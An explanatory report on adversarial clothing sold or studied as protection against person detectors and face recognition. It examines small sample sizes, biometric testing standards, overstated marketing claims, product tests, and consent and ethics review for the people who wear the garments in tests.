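Most clothing studies report the share of frames in which the attack succeeds, so a few people can provide many observations. For example, Zhu and colleagues took 5,220 pairs of images of just five volunteers wearing clothing designed to evade both visible-light and thermal detection.

Here are two invented tests in which five people each appear in 200 frames:

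| | Wearer 1 | Wearer 2 | Wearer 3 | Wearer 4 | Wearer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even result | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Uneven result | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 71% |

In the second test, the garment works very well for three people and poorly for two. A sixth person who wanted to rely on the garment would need to know which of these tables describes it. The visible-thermal clothes also succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, but the main text gives no results for individual volunteers, so readers cannot tell how much the success rate varied between them.

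Frames of the same person resemble one another because the body, the fit of the garment and often the light stay the same. Statisticians express this as a within-person correlation ρ, which is 0 if frames of one person are no more alike than frames of different people, and 1 if every frame of a person gives the same result. With N frames divided equally between k people, each person has m = N/k frames, and the number of independent frames that would carry the same information is

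effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 frames split equally among five people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 10. A correlation of 0.5 is high but not absurd. It would arise if a garment succeeded in about 85% of frames for half the population and 15% for the other half. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 48.

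If the 1,000 frames were independent, a success rate of 71% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. With an effective sample size of 10, the margin is about 28 points.

Filming for longer hardly helps. As the number of frames grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of k/ρ, which is 10 for five people and a correlation of 0.5. Adding ten more people would raise the limit to 30.

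Researchers do not have to guess the correlation. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which an industry body certifies fingerprint, face and similar login systems, describe a method that takes it into account. It is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected:

1. Draw as many people as took part in the test, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
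2. For each person drawn, draw from that person's own attempts in the same way.
3. Calculate the error rate for the new sample.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and see how widely the rates vary.

This method, applied to the invented tests with frames in place of attempts, gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 74% for the even result and 41% to 100% for the uneven one. Drawing individual frames, regardless of which person they show, would give 68% to 74% for both. Five people are too few for the method to be reliable, since it can only draw on the differences among those five, but its interval still reflects the uncertainty much better than one that treats every frame as a separate test.

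### One success and the claim it supports

The best reply to Albert and colleagues is that most of these papers are about security, and one repeatable attack is enough to show that a detector has a weakness. If one person in one shirt can repeatedly walk past a camera undetected, the detector is vulnerable, whatever the wearer's height or skin tone.

Security testers reason the same way. ISO/IEC's *Informační technologie* (2024), the Czech edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers tests of whether biometric systems can detect fake fingerprints, masks and other attack objects. It states that establishing whether a type of attack reproducibly succeeds does not take very many attempts. A product can perform well against a standard set of fakes and still fail its security evaluation because the evaluator has built one "golden fake" that reproducibly defeats it. Under the strictest procedure in the standard,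 an attack object counts as successful once it has fooled the detector twice.

The reply is correct, and small samples are therefore not a flaw in much of this research. But the success has to be repeatable, and it has to differ from what happens without the pattern, since detectors also miss some people in ordinary clothes. In the physical test by Zhu and colleagues, one detector missed as many as 19.6% of them.

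A security claim is that the attack works for someone, since an attacker can try ten accomplices and send in the one for whom the glasses work. A claim of protection is broader, because it means the attack works for nearly everyone who might depend on it. A protester has only their own face and body, and finds out about a failure after the camera has recorded them.

The two uses also require very different success rates. In its certification tests of login systems, the FIDO Alliance allows impostors to succeed with each type of attack object at most 15% of the time at the more lenient levels and 7% at the stricter ones. If a pair of glasses let impostors in 16% of the time, the system would fail at every level. A different pair that hid its wearer from a street camera 16% of the time would be of little use to a protester, because the camera would still recognise them on about five walks out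 of six.

A test with only a few wearers can't confirm that a garment protects everybody, but it can disprove it if the garment repeatedly fails for even one of them. Finding out how common such failures are takes many more people.

### Samples since 2020

The number of wearers has not grown steadily since the survey. The next table lists three later studies and the lower limit each could have reached if its garment had worked for every wearer and the wearers had been a random sample.

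| Study | Wearers | Reported characteristics | Best possible lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfi and colleagues, 2021, face mask | 30 | 15 men, 15 women | 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, shirt and trousers | 2 | aged 22 to 28, 178 to 188 cm tall | 16% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026, visible-thermal clothes | 5 | none in the main text | 48% |

Other recent studies fall in between, with eight people in the thermal coat and twenty in adversarial face paint, both in 2026.

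The mask study comes closest to supporting a claim of protection. For each control mask, at least 24 of the 30 participants escaped identification in the adversarial mask but not in the control. Differences between participants cannot explain this, because the same people wore every mask. In total, 29 of the 30 escaped identification in the adversarial mask, which gives a lower limit of 83% for the success rate. That limit depends on how well the participants represent other people, and the paper does not report their ages or skin tones. The limit also applies only to the corridor, camera and recognition model in the test.

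The study shows that a larger sample is feasible. Thirty people each walking down a corridor seven times makes 210 short walks, which is little work compared with the computing that goes into these patterns. Albert and colleagues are probably right that incentives are partly to blame, since academics gain little from testing more people when they could move on to the next paper.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that one set of clothes could defeat nine defences, and two wearers were enough for that. A security team that relied on those defences should take the result seriously. But the published rates are averages over two young people, both taller than the average man in most countries. If each rate comes from 128 frames, as the percentages suggest, and the within-person correlation were 0.5, those frames would carry about as much information as four independent ones. The two-frame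 difference between 81.25% against one defence and 82.81% against another is therefore no evidence that the two defences would perform differently on other wearers.

### What biometric testing standards require

Engineers who test fingerprint readers and face recognition have faced the same statistical problem for decades. ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), distinguishes the test crew (the people in the test) from the target population (the people who will use the system). It also distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored samples, a scenario evaluation has a test crew use a complete system in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation measures a system where it is actually used. Most digital tests of adversarial patterns resemble technology evaluations, and the corridor test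 of the face mask resembles a scenario evaluation.

Biometric testers use two rules of thumb for sample size. Under the Rule of 3, if a test produces no errors in N independent trials, testers can be 95% confident (one-sided) that the true error rate is at most 3/N. So if 30 wearers had no failures, the failure rate would be at most about 10% at that confidence. Under the Rule of 30, a test must produce at least 30 errors for testers to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, for example between 7% and 13% when the measured rate is 10%. The face mask failed for one wearer in 30, and at that rate researchers would need about 900 wearers to see 30 failures.

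Neither rule transfers directly to adversarial clothing. ISO/IEC 19795-1 excludes people who are trying to subvert the system. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers them, and distinguishes impostors from "concealers", who want to avoid being recognised. But it applies the Rule of 30 to genuine users, whom an oversensitive system might turn away, and not to attackers, which makes sense for a standard designed to protect the system. If the garment is the product, its wearers are the users and it fails when the camera recognises one of them, so the rules for genuine users become the relevant ones.

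The FIDO Alliance requires its laboratories to use at least 15 people in tests with attack objects. To measure ordinary error rates, they need 25 people at the basic levels and 100 or 245 at the higher ones, depending on the programme. The figure of 245 comes from counting pairs. Comparing each of 245 people with every other gives 29,890 pairs, and no false matches among them would put the false match rate at about 3/29,890, or 0.01%. This does not make 245 a useful target for clothing tests, because each wearer counts only once.

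The figure of 25 is closer to what a garment test would need, but it assumes a lower confidence level. The FIDO Alliance uses a one-sided 80% limit, which changes the 3 in the Rule of 3 to 1.61. With no errors among 25 people, the error rate is at most 1.61/25, or 6.4%. The two-sided 95% interval used above would allow an error rate of almost 14%. A company may accept the looser limit for a login system that falls back on a password, but someone hiding from a hostile government has no fallback.

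The FIDO Alliance's rules on who takes part address the complaint about convenience samples. For error-rate tests, each of three age bands (18 to 30, 31 to 50, and 51 or over) must make up 25% to 40% of participants. The same range applies to each of three skin-tone bands based on the ten-point Monk scale. Men and women must each make up 40% to 60%. The document warns that a company's employees may differ from its users in education, culture and other ways that affect the results. Albert and colleagues give a similar warning about researchers who test on their coworkers. Both wearers in the nine-defence experiment would fall into the youngest age band.

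Quotas make a sample more balanced, but they don't make the results for each group precise. The FIDO Alliance therefore requires 245 people for its optional comparison between demographic groups, with more than 50 in each group it analyses. If a garment worked for all 50 people in a group, the lower limit on its success rate for that group would be 93%.

### A minimum report

Researchers who can afford only a few wearers can still report enough for others to judge the result, or to combine it with later ones. ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires evaluators to describe how they made each attack object, whether they customised it for a particular person, how much training its user received and how many times they presented it. Albert and colleagues ask for methods that others can replicate and for a clear statement of the limits of a trial, in the introduction and conclusion as well as the methods. Together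 with what a reader needs to calculate an interval, this suggests that a paper on a physical test should report at least:

- the population that the claim is about, and whether the claim is that the attack can work or that it protects its users
- the number of wearers, how the researchers found them, and how many were authors, colleagues or friends
- the wearers' ages, sex, height and build, and for attacks on face recognition also their skin tones on a named scale
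- whether the researchers computed the pattern for a particular wearer or used any wearer's photographs to compute it
- the size and fit of the object, how people wore it, and whether they could see the model's output and adjust their position
- the postures, movements, distances and camera angles that each wearer went through
- the number of videos and frames for each wearer, and how the researchers selected the frames
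- the definition of success, with its thresholds, for a frame and for a wearer as a whole
- each wearer's results, with the adversarial object and with a control of the same shape and size
- an interval calculated by resampling people before frames, or a plain statement that the sample is too small for one
- every wearer, session or target that the researchers left out, and the reason

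## Adversarial clothing sold as protection from surveillance

Adversarial clothing is already on sale, but buyers rarely get the information listed above. Instead, they get a product description or a headline, and the claims in either can go far beyond what any test has shown.

### From a paper to a shop

Wu and colleagues called their paper *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, although their sweatshirts, worn by one person, succeeded only about half the time against YOLOv2. Journalists repeated the phrase. *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* gives the 50% rate in its text, but anyone who reads only the headline will think the garment works against such models in general. Albert and colleagues list further coverage, including a long New Yorker story about the cloak and a Boing Boing headline about the infrared cap. That headline said the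 cap's light could make software think "anyone is anyone else", although only one person wore the cap in its physical test.

Albert and colleagues concede that the media often exaggerate such research, and that neither team claims to have invented an invisibility cloak or mask. They still expect researchers to be careful about what they say outside their papers. They cite a page on an online clothing shop, under the username "invisibilitycloak", as an example of public claims that went beyond what the tests showed.

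Quartz reported in 2019 that the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues had gone viral, which probably encouraged the sale of "adversarial" T-shirts on sites such as Redbubble and Teespring. Xue Lin, who worked on the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues, doubted that the shop versions worked, since even her team's carefully optimised pattern succeeded less than 60% of the time. Heikki Huttunen, a machine learning researcher at the University of Tampere, thought none of them could fool current systems. Quartz did not report any tests of the shirts on sale.

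The 57% success rate is a share of video frames, and a detection in any one of the other frames may set off an alarm. Quartz therefore underestimated the failure rate when it concluded from the 57% that the best available shirt would fail about 43% of the time.

### Patterns for person detectors, sold against face recognition

Adversarial Apparel's 2026 shop page *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises patterns that "disrupt facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection". Those are three separate tasks, and a T-shirt does not cover the face.

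Coverage of the Italian knitwear brand Cap_able mixes up person detection and face recognition. The New York Sun's headline is *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, but Cap_able tested its designs on YOLO, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Rachele Didero, the brand's founder, puts the success rate with YOLO at about 60%. The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* explains this figure as the software identifying "a giraffe, say, but not a human face". However, the standard version of YOLO has categories for giraffes and people but none for faces, so the 60% figure is not evidence about face recognition.

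A "giraffe" box on the sweater may not mean that the wearer was hidden, because the detector can also draw a "person" box around the whole wearer in the same frame.

NtechLab, a company that sells face recognition, ran its software on Cap_able's own demonstration video and reported that it had detected every face. It also sent videos to Biometric Update that show its software recognising people in the clothes. NtechLab has a commercial interest in this result, and other systems might do worse. But Cap_able made the demonstration video to show its clothes working, so NtechLab did not stage those scenes to make them fail.

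The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a 2026 shirt with blurry green and pink shapes in response to new police cameras with object recognition at a Berlin subway station. Weckert claims only that the shirt works against YOLO, because the police will not disclose which software they use. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing before a camera that ran YOLO. The "person" box disappeared whenever Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler took it away. Ravenscroft (2026), in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, however, introduces the shirt as one that "cannot be detected using AI video systems".

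Koebler's demonstration is a physical test of the same person in front of the camera, with and without the shirt. However, Koebler held the shirt up like a patch instead of wearing it, and the article mentions no plain shirt for comparison.

### The Mozilla Foundation's product tests

Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers five clothing brands and Reflectacles, glasses that block, absorb or reflect the infrared light some cameras use to map a face. The reviewer, a journalist in Paris, set up an Imou consumer security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human. They walked in front of it without any of the products, then again in each one. They also ran two other checks, using face login and a model trained to recognise body poses.

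| Product | Camera's "human" alert | Face login | Pose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelo Pomelo, four products | no alert | not reported | found the wearer |
| AntiAI Clothing, all garments | no alert | not reported | found the wearer |
| Reflectacles glasses | alert | failed on an iPhone and a Windows computer | not reported |

The clothes did better than Huttunen's 2019 opinion would suggest, and a whole walk without an alert is a stricter measure than a share of frames. But the test involved only one person and one home camera, and the reviewer does not say how many times they repeated each walk. They list Cap_able, Oogaly and RiotAssembly among the brands tested but give no separate results for them. They also did not use an ordinary shirt with a loud print as a control. Some home cameras limit how often they send alerts, so a missing alert does not prove that the detector missed the person.

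The result with the pose model may matter more on the street. A pose model estimates the position of the body and its limbs, and it detected people the Imou camera had missed. According to Koebler, many AI cameras can detect when a person is lying on the ground. A system with that function may well use pose estimation, in which case a shirt that defeats YOLO might not help.

The glasses had the opposite effect to the clothes. The camera detected their wearer, but the phone could not recognise the face. This is useful evidence about face logins that rely on infrared, but it is of little use for judging a street camera that records visible light by day.

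Prices ranged from $8 for a mask by AntiAI Clothing to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment. Yelo Pomelo reported 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, though not all were of designs meant to thwart recognition software.

### noRecognition and its 31.7 million tests

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, founded noRecognition to find one pattern that works against many models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me". The search took 31.7 million digital tests, and the brand promises patterns that can scramble 11 models. A crowdfunding campaign with a goal of $5,000 had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August 2026, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

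The number of tests shows how widely Swearingen searched, not how well the clothes work. Suppose a detector misses people in 10% of images whatever they wear, and a program tries a million useless patterns on 20 images each. By chance, about seven of the patterns will seem to hide people in at least 10 of their 20 images. Showing that these patterns are useless requires testing them on new images.

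hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post that summarises noRecognition's research, describes digital tests on people whose images were not used to compute the pattern. A pattern covering the whole garment hid them from a commercial surveillance camera's detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). According to the blog, the project also tests a plain black garment as a control and subtracts its success rate from the pattern's. If the blog is accurate, these 240 tests are better evidence than the millions of other tests. The 11 models are five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition networks, so a result on one kind does not show how well the pattern works on the others.

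There is much less evidence from physical tests. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) described testing printed fabric on physical cameras as a goal. The first public physical test, in August, used a car. TechSpot reports that Swearingen helped cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drive it past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras many American police departments use. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. A car is much larger than a shirt and does not crease, so even a complete success would not show whether the clothes work. Fast Company Middle East gives no results from printed fabric. Part of the crowdfunded money will pay for fabric and cameras, so fabric tests may follow.

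Independent testers would find the clothes hard to check. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them, but this also keeps the patterns from testers. Each garment comes in a run of 50, and each item has a different pattern generated for one person. As with the hat stickers, testing one T-shirt would not show that the other 49 work.

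### Patterns that go out of date

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls adversarial clothing a cool idea but worries that it is "mostly security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2026) gives two reasons: nobody has grounds to trust the clothes without serious testing, and even a tested pattern may stop working when the software changes. Schneier also quotes a critic named Bell, who said in a July 2026 Guardian article that "none of these products are tried and tested". The Mozilla tests are an exception, though they are hardly the serious testing Schneier has in mind. Schneier is also not entirely independent of Albert and colleagues, who thank him for his support in their 2020 survey.

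The designers largely accept the second point. Didero told The New York Sun that the garments cannot stay effective forever, and Weckert plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. Huttunen estimated that a company could defeat a shirt within a few days by filming people in it, marking them by hand and retraining the detector. A designer with access to the retrained model could then compute a new pattern, but that would not help anyone who had already bought the old shirt. Liang and colleagues tested eleven models, and each found at least 95% of people in older adversarial shirts, which supports Schneier's point.

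TechSpot notes that noRecognition's pattern does not stop a camera from recording. A police force that keeps its footage can run newer software on it years later, so a shirt that worked on the day of a protest could fail afterwards.

### Who bears the cost of failure

A wearer may be arrested if a garment fails, and the seller still keeps the money. Albert and colleagues do not identify the advocates who had approached them about high-risk uses, or describe anyone who came to harm. Their account is evidence that people at risk want such tools, but not of how often the tools have failed their users. They note that computer vision already helps to track dissidents and identify protesters, and warn that poorly tested attacks could add to the discrimination and prosecution that minorities face.

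Even a good garment can fail someone who passes many cameras. If it has a 90% chance of hiding its wearer from each camera, and the chances are independent, the wearer gets past ten cameras undetected only about 35% of the time.

A conspicuous shirt that fails to prevent detection may be worse than a plain one. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that American police had searched camera footage at least hundreds of times for specific people, using descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". A shirt with pink and green blobs would be just as easy to describe.

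404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that the most effective gear may be ordinary clothes that people already own. Ordinary clothes don't guarantee protection either. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, the system still identified most people in a standard blue mask. Covering the face can also attract the police. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes how officers in London surrounded and fined a man who had covered his face to avoid a scan.

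### Clothes as a visible protest

Many designers also want to draw attention to surveillance. Didero says in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that Cap_able's garments exist "to make a problem visible and to provoke a reaction". Weckert wants to teach people about surveillance and show them that they don't have to simply accept it. Even Bell, who considers the products untested, values them as a visible sign of resistance. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak*, also considers them better as a statement than as reliable protection.

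Adversarial clothing can work as protest for buyers who know what they are getting, because a protest shirt succeeds when other people notice it, whether or not it hides the wearer from a detector. That does not help someone who bought a sweater after reading a headline that said it made wearers invisible. Designers can serve both kinds of buyer by naming the model they tested and stating what they do not know, as Weckert does without weakening the protest.

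### Why research seldom serves the wearers

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked to the field's values to explain why researchers might not be building and testing better clothes for people who need protection. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. The team found 91 accepted papers on attacks and defences, 88 of which included the statement, and at least two of the team's four members read each paper.

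| View in the statement | Yes | No | Unclear or not discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models robust is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Some researchers design adversarial clothing to reveal weaknesses that engineers can fix, but once a weakness is fixed, a shirt that relies on it stops working for the person wearing it.

The statements are weak evidence of what researchers believe, since 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. The team also devised and applied the categories itself. Its explanation is plausible, but a count of opinions cannot show that these values keep researchers from making tools for wearers. Money and the effort of recruiting volunteers could matter as much. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) also says that most work in the field does not prioritize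 socially beneficial uses.

Some recent work starts from the wearer, such as the simple face paint by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked what people would do if they did not want to be recognised, which produced 120 ideas. The team tried 50 in the laboratory, and 19 got past the software. From these they built seven disguises that need little skill to make and no knowledge of algorithms. Fourteen white participants wore them through a corridor, a hall and a control gate, and a larger test at the gate involved 39 white, brown and black participants. The team also found that face recognition systems had improved between 2021 and 2024, so even disguises tested this carefully would need retesting.

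## Consent and ethics review for the people who wear the objects

Testing an adversarial object on more people means filming more people, and sometimes putting lamps or paint on their faces. Albert and colleagues found that none of the seven papers they surveyed discussed consent procedures or formal approval by an ethics review board. Only the infrared cap paper discussed harm to participants, citing "potential medical risks" as the reason for recruiting so few.

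Researchers can obtain consent without mentioning it in their paper, so this finding is about reporting and not necessarily about conduct. Albert and colleagues suspect that some researchers did not think of the wearers as study participants, because the wearers were the researchers themselves or their friends. A researcher who tests their own shirt knows what they have agreed to, but a friend who wears it may not know who will keep the footage, what the researchers will use it for or how to leave the study later.

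### What a wearer needs to know

The Common Rule is the main US federal regulation on research with people. The version in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires researchers to explain a study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks, and how far they will keep records confidential. They must also tell participants that they can refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

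Most clothing tests pose few physical risks. An insulated coat is uncomfortable in summer, face paint can irritate skin, and a hat pulled down to the eyes makes it easier to trip. The infrared cap may be more dangerous because its light could be stronger than sunlight, and a wearer who cannot see it would not know to look away.

Participants need more explanation when a test uses their face data. To test their 2016 glasses, Sharif and colleagues trained a network to recognise a group that included five people from their own laboratory. A consent form for such a test should cover both being filmed in the glasses and becoming one of the names that the model can output, because a person might agree to the first but not the second. It should also list who else will receive the photographs or the model. The Common Rule requires researchers who collect identifiable private information to say whether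 they might remove the identifiers and reuse it in later studies without asking again. Removing the name from a photograph of a face is not enough, because the face itself identifies the person.

Training also complicates withdrawal. If one of those five people had changed their mind afterwards, deleting their photographs would have left a network that could still recognise them. The researchers would have had to retrain it and then recompute every pair of glasses designed to fool it. The Common Rule requires researchers to explain, where appropriate, what happens when someone withdraws. For these tests, the explanation should include a date after which the researchers can no longer remove a person from the model or the results.

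### When US law requires a review

Albert and colleagues write that US researchers are "legally required to consult an institutional review board" when their research involves human subjects. The board must have at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

This is too broad as a statement of federal law. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own test and films its own staff, although state or local law may add requirements. At least two of the seven papers also came from outside the United States, the cardboard patch paper from Belgium and the hat sticker paper from Russia.

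The statement was closer to the truth for American universities in 2020 than it is now. At that time, a university could check a box on a form to promise the government that it would apply the Common Rule to all its research, whoever paid for it. Universities file the form with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that oversees these rules. HHS reports that OHRP updated the form in March 2026. According to *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, by the research ethics training provider CITI Program, the update removes the box. Universities may still apply the same standards to privately funded work, but OHRP will not oversee it. For a shirt test without federal money, the duty to consult a board now comes mainly from the university's own policy. Some states, such as Virginia, had tied their own protections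 to the old box and may need to change their laws.

Even when a study has federal funding, the rule applies only if the wearer is a "human subject", meaning a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Dressing someone in a patterned shirt and filming them is clearly an interaction. It is less clear whether the information obtained is "about" the wearer, because a laboratory could argue that it is studying the detector and that the wearer only displays the print.

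That argument is plausible for a sweatshirt test that records only whether the detector drew a box. It is much weaker for face recognition, where the similarity score measures the wearer's face. It fails altogether once researchers compare results by height, age or skin tone. A study that follows Albert and colleagues' advice on reporting is therefore more clearly research on human subjects than most of the studies they criticise.

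The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A laboratory could therefore call filming two colleagues a demonstration rather than research only if it did not generalise from the demonstration. Albert and colleagues likewise argue, on ethical grounds, that researchers who make general claims about real-world use ought to consult a board.

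Many harmless tests are exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers brief, painless interventions with adults who agree in advance to take part and to be recorded. It also requires that one of three things be true: nobody can readily identify the participants from the records, disclosure would not reasonably put them at risk of legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation, or a board has carried out a limited review of the privacy arrangements. Another exemption covers studies of identifiable information that is already public. Here is how the rule would probably apply to some invented tests:

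| Test | Does the Common Rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant films adults in patterned shirts | Yes, but an exemption is likely |
| The same university points strong infrared lamps at their faces | Yes, and an exemption is unlikely |
| The same university films children in patterned hats | Yes, and the exemption for harmless tests covers only adults |
| The same university pastes patches onto public photographs | Probably exempt |
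| A company films its own staff at its own expense | Usually not |

The third row describes a realistic case, since the youngest person to wear one of Komkov and Petiushko's hat stickers was five. Confusion about these boundaries is common beyond computer vision. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) reports that "When is IRB approval required?" was a frequent question in the emails the office received from 2020 to 2024.

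An ethics review would not have addressed all of Albert and colleagues' concerns, because under the Common Rule boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they weigh. A board can stop a laboratory from burning a volunteer's skin, but it is not responsible for the danger to a protester who later relies on the published design.

### Researchers, students and colleagues as wearers

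According to the University of Houston's *Self-Experimentation*, federal regulations neither mention researchers who take part in their own studies nor distinguish them from recruited participants. The university therefore requires the usual review and consent form. If the researchers are the only participants, the form must include a statement that they are performing the procedures on themselves voluntarily. The main concern is that enthusiasm for a new idea may outweigh a researcher's care for their own welfare. The University of British Columbia's *Self experimentation* sets out a similar requirement in Canada.

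Other institutions are stricter. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *111.9 Organization Policy on Investigators as Study Participants* (2025) generally discourages study team members from taking part in their own research, and requires the head of the study to justify each request to do so. None of these policies binds a computer vision laboratory elsewhere, but the three authors who wore the 2016 glasses would have counted as human subjects under any of them.

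Oregon State University's *What if I want to enroll in my own research study?* adds that a review lets a neutral third party question the credibility of the data. This matters for adversarial objects because a designer who tests their own object knows which way to face and how to keep the print flat, and wants the attack to work. The man who tested the infrared cap adjusted the lamps while watching his score on a screen, and a stranger who had only put on the cap might have done much worse.

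Colleagues and students may feel pressured to take part in tests. The Common Rule requires researchers to seek consent in a way that minimises "coercion or undue influence". Its examples of vulnerable people include children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people. Students and junior staff are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. Johns Hopkins Medicine also warns that separate policies on employees and students may apply.

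Suppose a supervisor needs a fifth wearer before a conference deadline and asks a doctoral student, who depends on the supervisor for references and perhaps for a salary. The student could not refuse confidentially in a group of six, because the supervisor will watch the footage and see who is missing. If the student is also an author of the paper, stopping halfway through would damage their publication. This does not show that anyone pressured the wearers in the seven papers, but recruiting from outside the laboratory, through someone who does not supervise the volunteers, would avoid most of the problem.

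### Practice since 2020

Some later papers report more. Zhang and colleagues recruited two people, whom they call actors, to test one outfit against nine defences. The ethics committee of Tsinghua University's psychology department approved the recruitment and the procedures. The researchers work in computer science and related fields, so a team without its own ethics committee can evidently use another department's. The approval doesn't establish that two people were enough for the test, because a committee can review participants' safety without assessing the sample size.

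Bagley and colleagues address consent in one sentence: "For experiments using real people, informed consent has been obtained." They do not name a review board or describe what the participants agreed to. Their ethics section discusses the malicious use of patches but not the people who held them. Still, this is more than Albert and colleagues found in any of the seven papers, and most of the physical testing used cardboard cut-outs instead of people.

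The US Air Force's research office funded this Australian study. The Common Rule covers research abroad that the US government supports, although an agency may accept foreign procedures that protect participants at least as well. In principle, the rule could apply to the few people who held patches in Adelaide, but not to a privately funded test in California.

Researchers can also avoid recruiting anyone by using existing photographs. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) displayed photographs of 50 people on a laptop and filmed the screen with a phone for eight seconds at a time, with and without interference. They attacked the phone's camera directly, without an adversarial pattern, using a copper loop around the phone whose electromagnetic field produced faint vertical lines in the picture.

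Fitzsimmons and Czajka chose this method mainly because other laboratories can repeat it and because research without human subjects is simpler. It also kept people away from the loop. They used US exposure limits to calculate that members of the public should stay at least 2.1 feet (64 cm) from the loop's centre, which is farther than most people hold a phone to unlock it. The minimum for workers was 1.6 feet (49 cm). These distances are based on exposure averaged over 30 minutes for the public and 6 minutes for workers.

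Using photographs on a screen instead of live participants weakens the study more than Fitzsimmons and Czajka recognize. They argue that live participants would have added little, because the recognition models already made few errors on the footage without interference. But they calculated those error rates by comparing frames from the same clip of a photograph, which is weak evidence of how the models would perform on a live face that turns, blinks and changes expression.

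The method also leaves part of the consent question open. The owners of the photograph collection allowed the new videos to be shared, but whether the 50 people in the photographs would have agreed depends on what they were told when they were photographed. US rules often do not require anyone to ask them, because public information is exempt.

### What conferences now ask for

Conferences can reach researchers whom the Common Rule does not, since a paper from Beijing or from a private company goes through the same submission system as one from an American university. The two large computer vision conferences below both had rules on human participants in 2026, but with different demands:

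| | ECCV 2026 | CVPR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | A statement of approval or exemption, with the committee's name where appropriate | A statement of approval is enough |
| No approval | Not accepted as an alternative to approval or exemption | Authors explain how they obtained the data |
| Consent | A statement that participants agreed to take part, to publication, or both | If there is no approval, a discussion of whether and how participants consented |

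The rules of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) come partly from its publisher, Springer Nature, and papers that break them may be removed from the proceedings. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) lets authors put the explanation in the supplementary material. It encourages, but does not require, users of existing datasets to check whether the people in them consented. At both conferences, reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, and the organisers expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional cases.

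Bagley and colleagues' single sentence would not fully satisfy either conference's rules. It does not name an approval or exemption, which ECCV requires, or explain how the participants consented, which CVPR asks of studies without approval. A statement is also easy to write, and neither conference asks authors to submit the consent form.

Both conferences pay more attention to how others might misuse a method. They give new adversarial attacks as an example of research that could help malicious people, and they expect the researchers to offer defences. That makes sense for glasses that open someone else's phone. It makes less sense for a shirt meant to protect dissidents, because the researchers would be publishing a way to defeat the shirt along with its design.

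Albert and colleagues single out one security conference, PETS, which specialises in privacy technology. By 2020, it required authors to acknowledge the limits of their work for particular populations. This rule addresses a gap that review boards leave, because people outside the study can learn from these acknowledgements whether they can rely on the result.

### Recruiting the people most at risk

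Albert and colleagues recommend that researchers recruit from the groups that surveillance affects most. Otherwise, people in those groups may rely on designs that nobody has tried on anyone like them. But taking part creates a video of their faces, often with a record of their age, body and ethnicity, in a study of how to evade cameras. A leak could embarrass a software engineer, but it could lead to the arrest of a sex worker in a place where the work is illegal.

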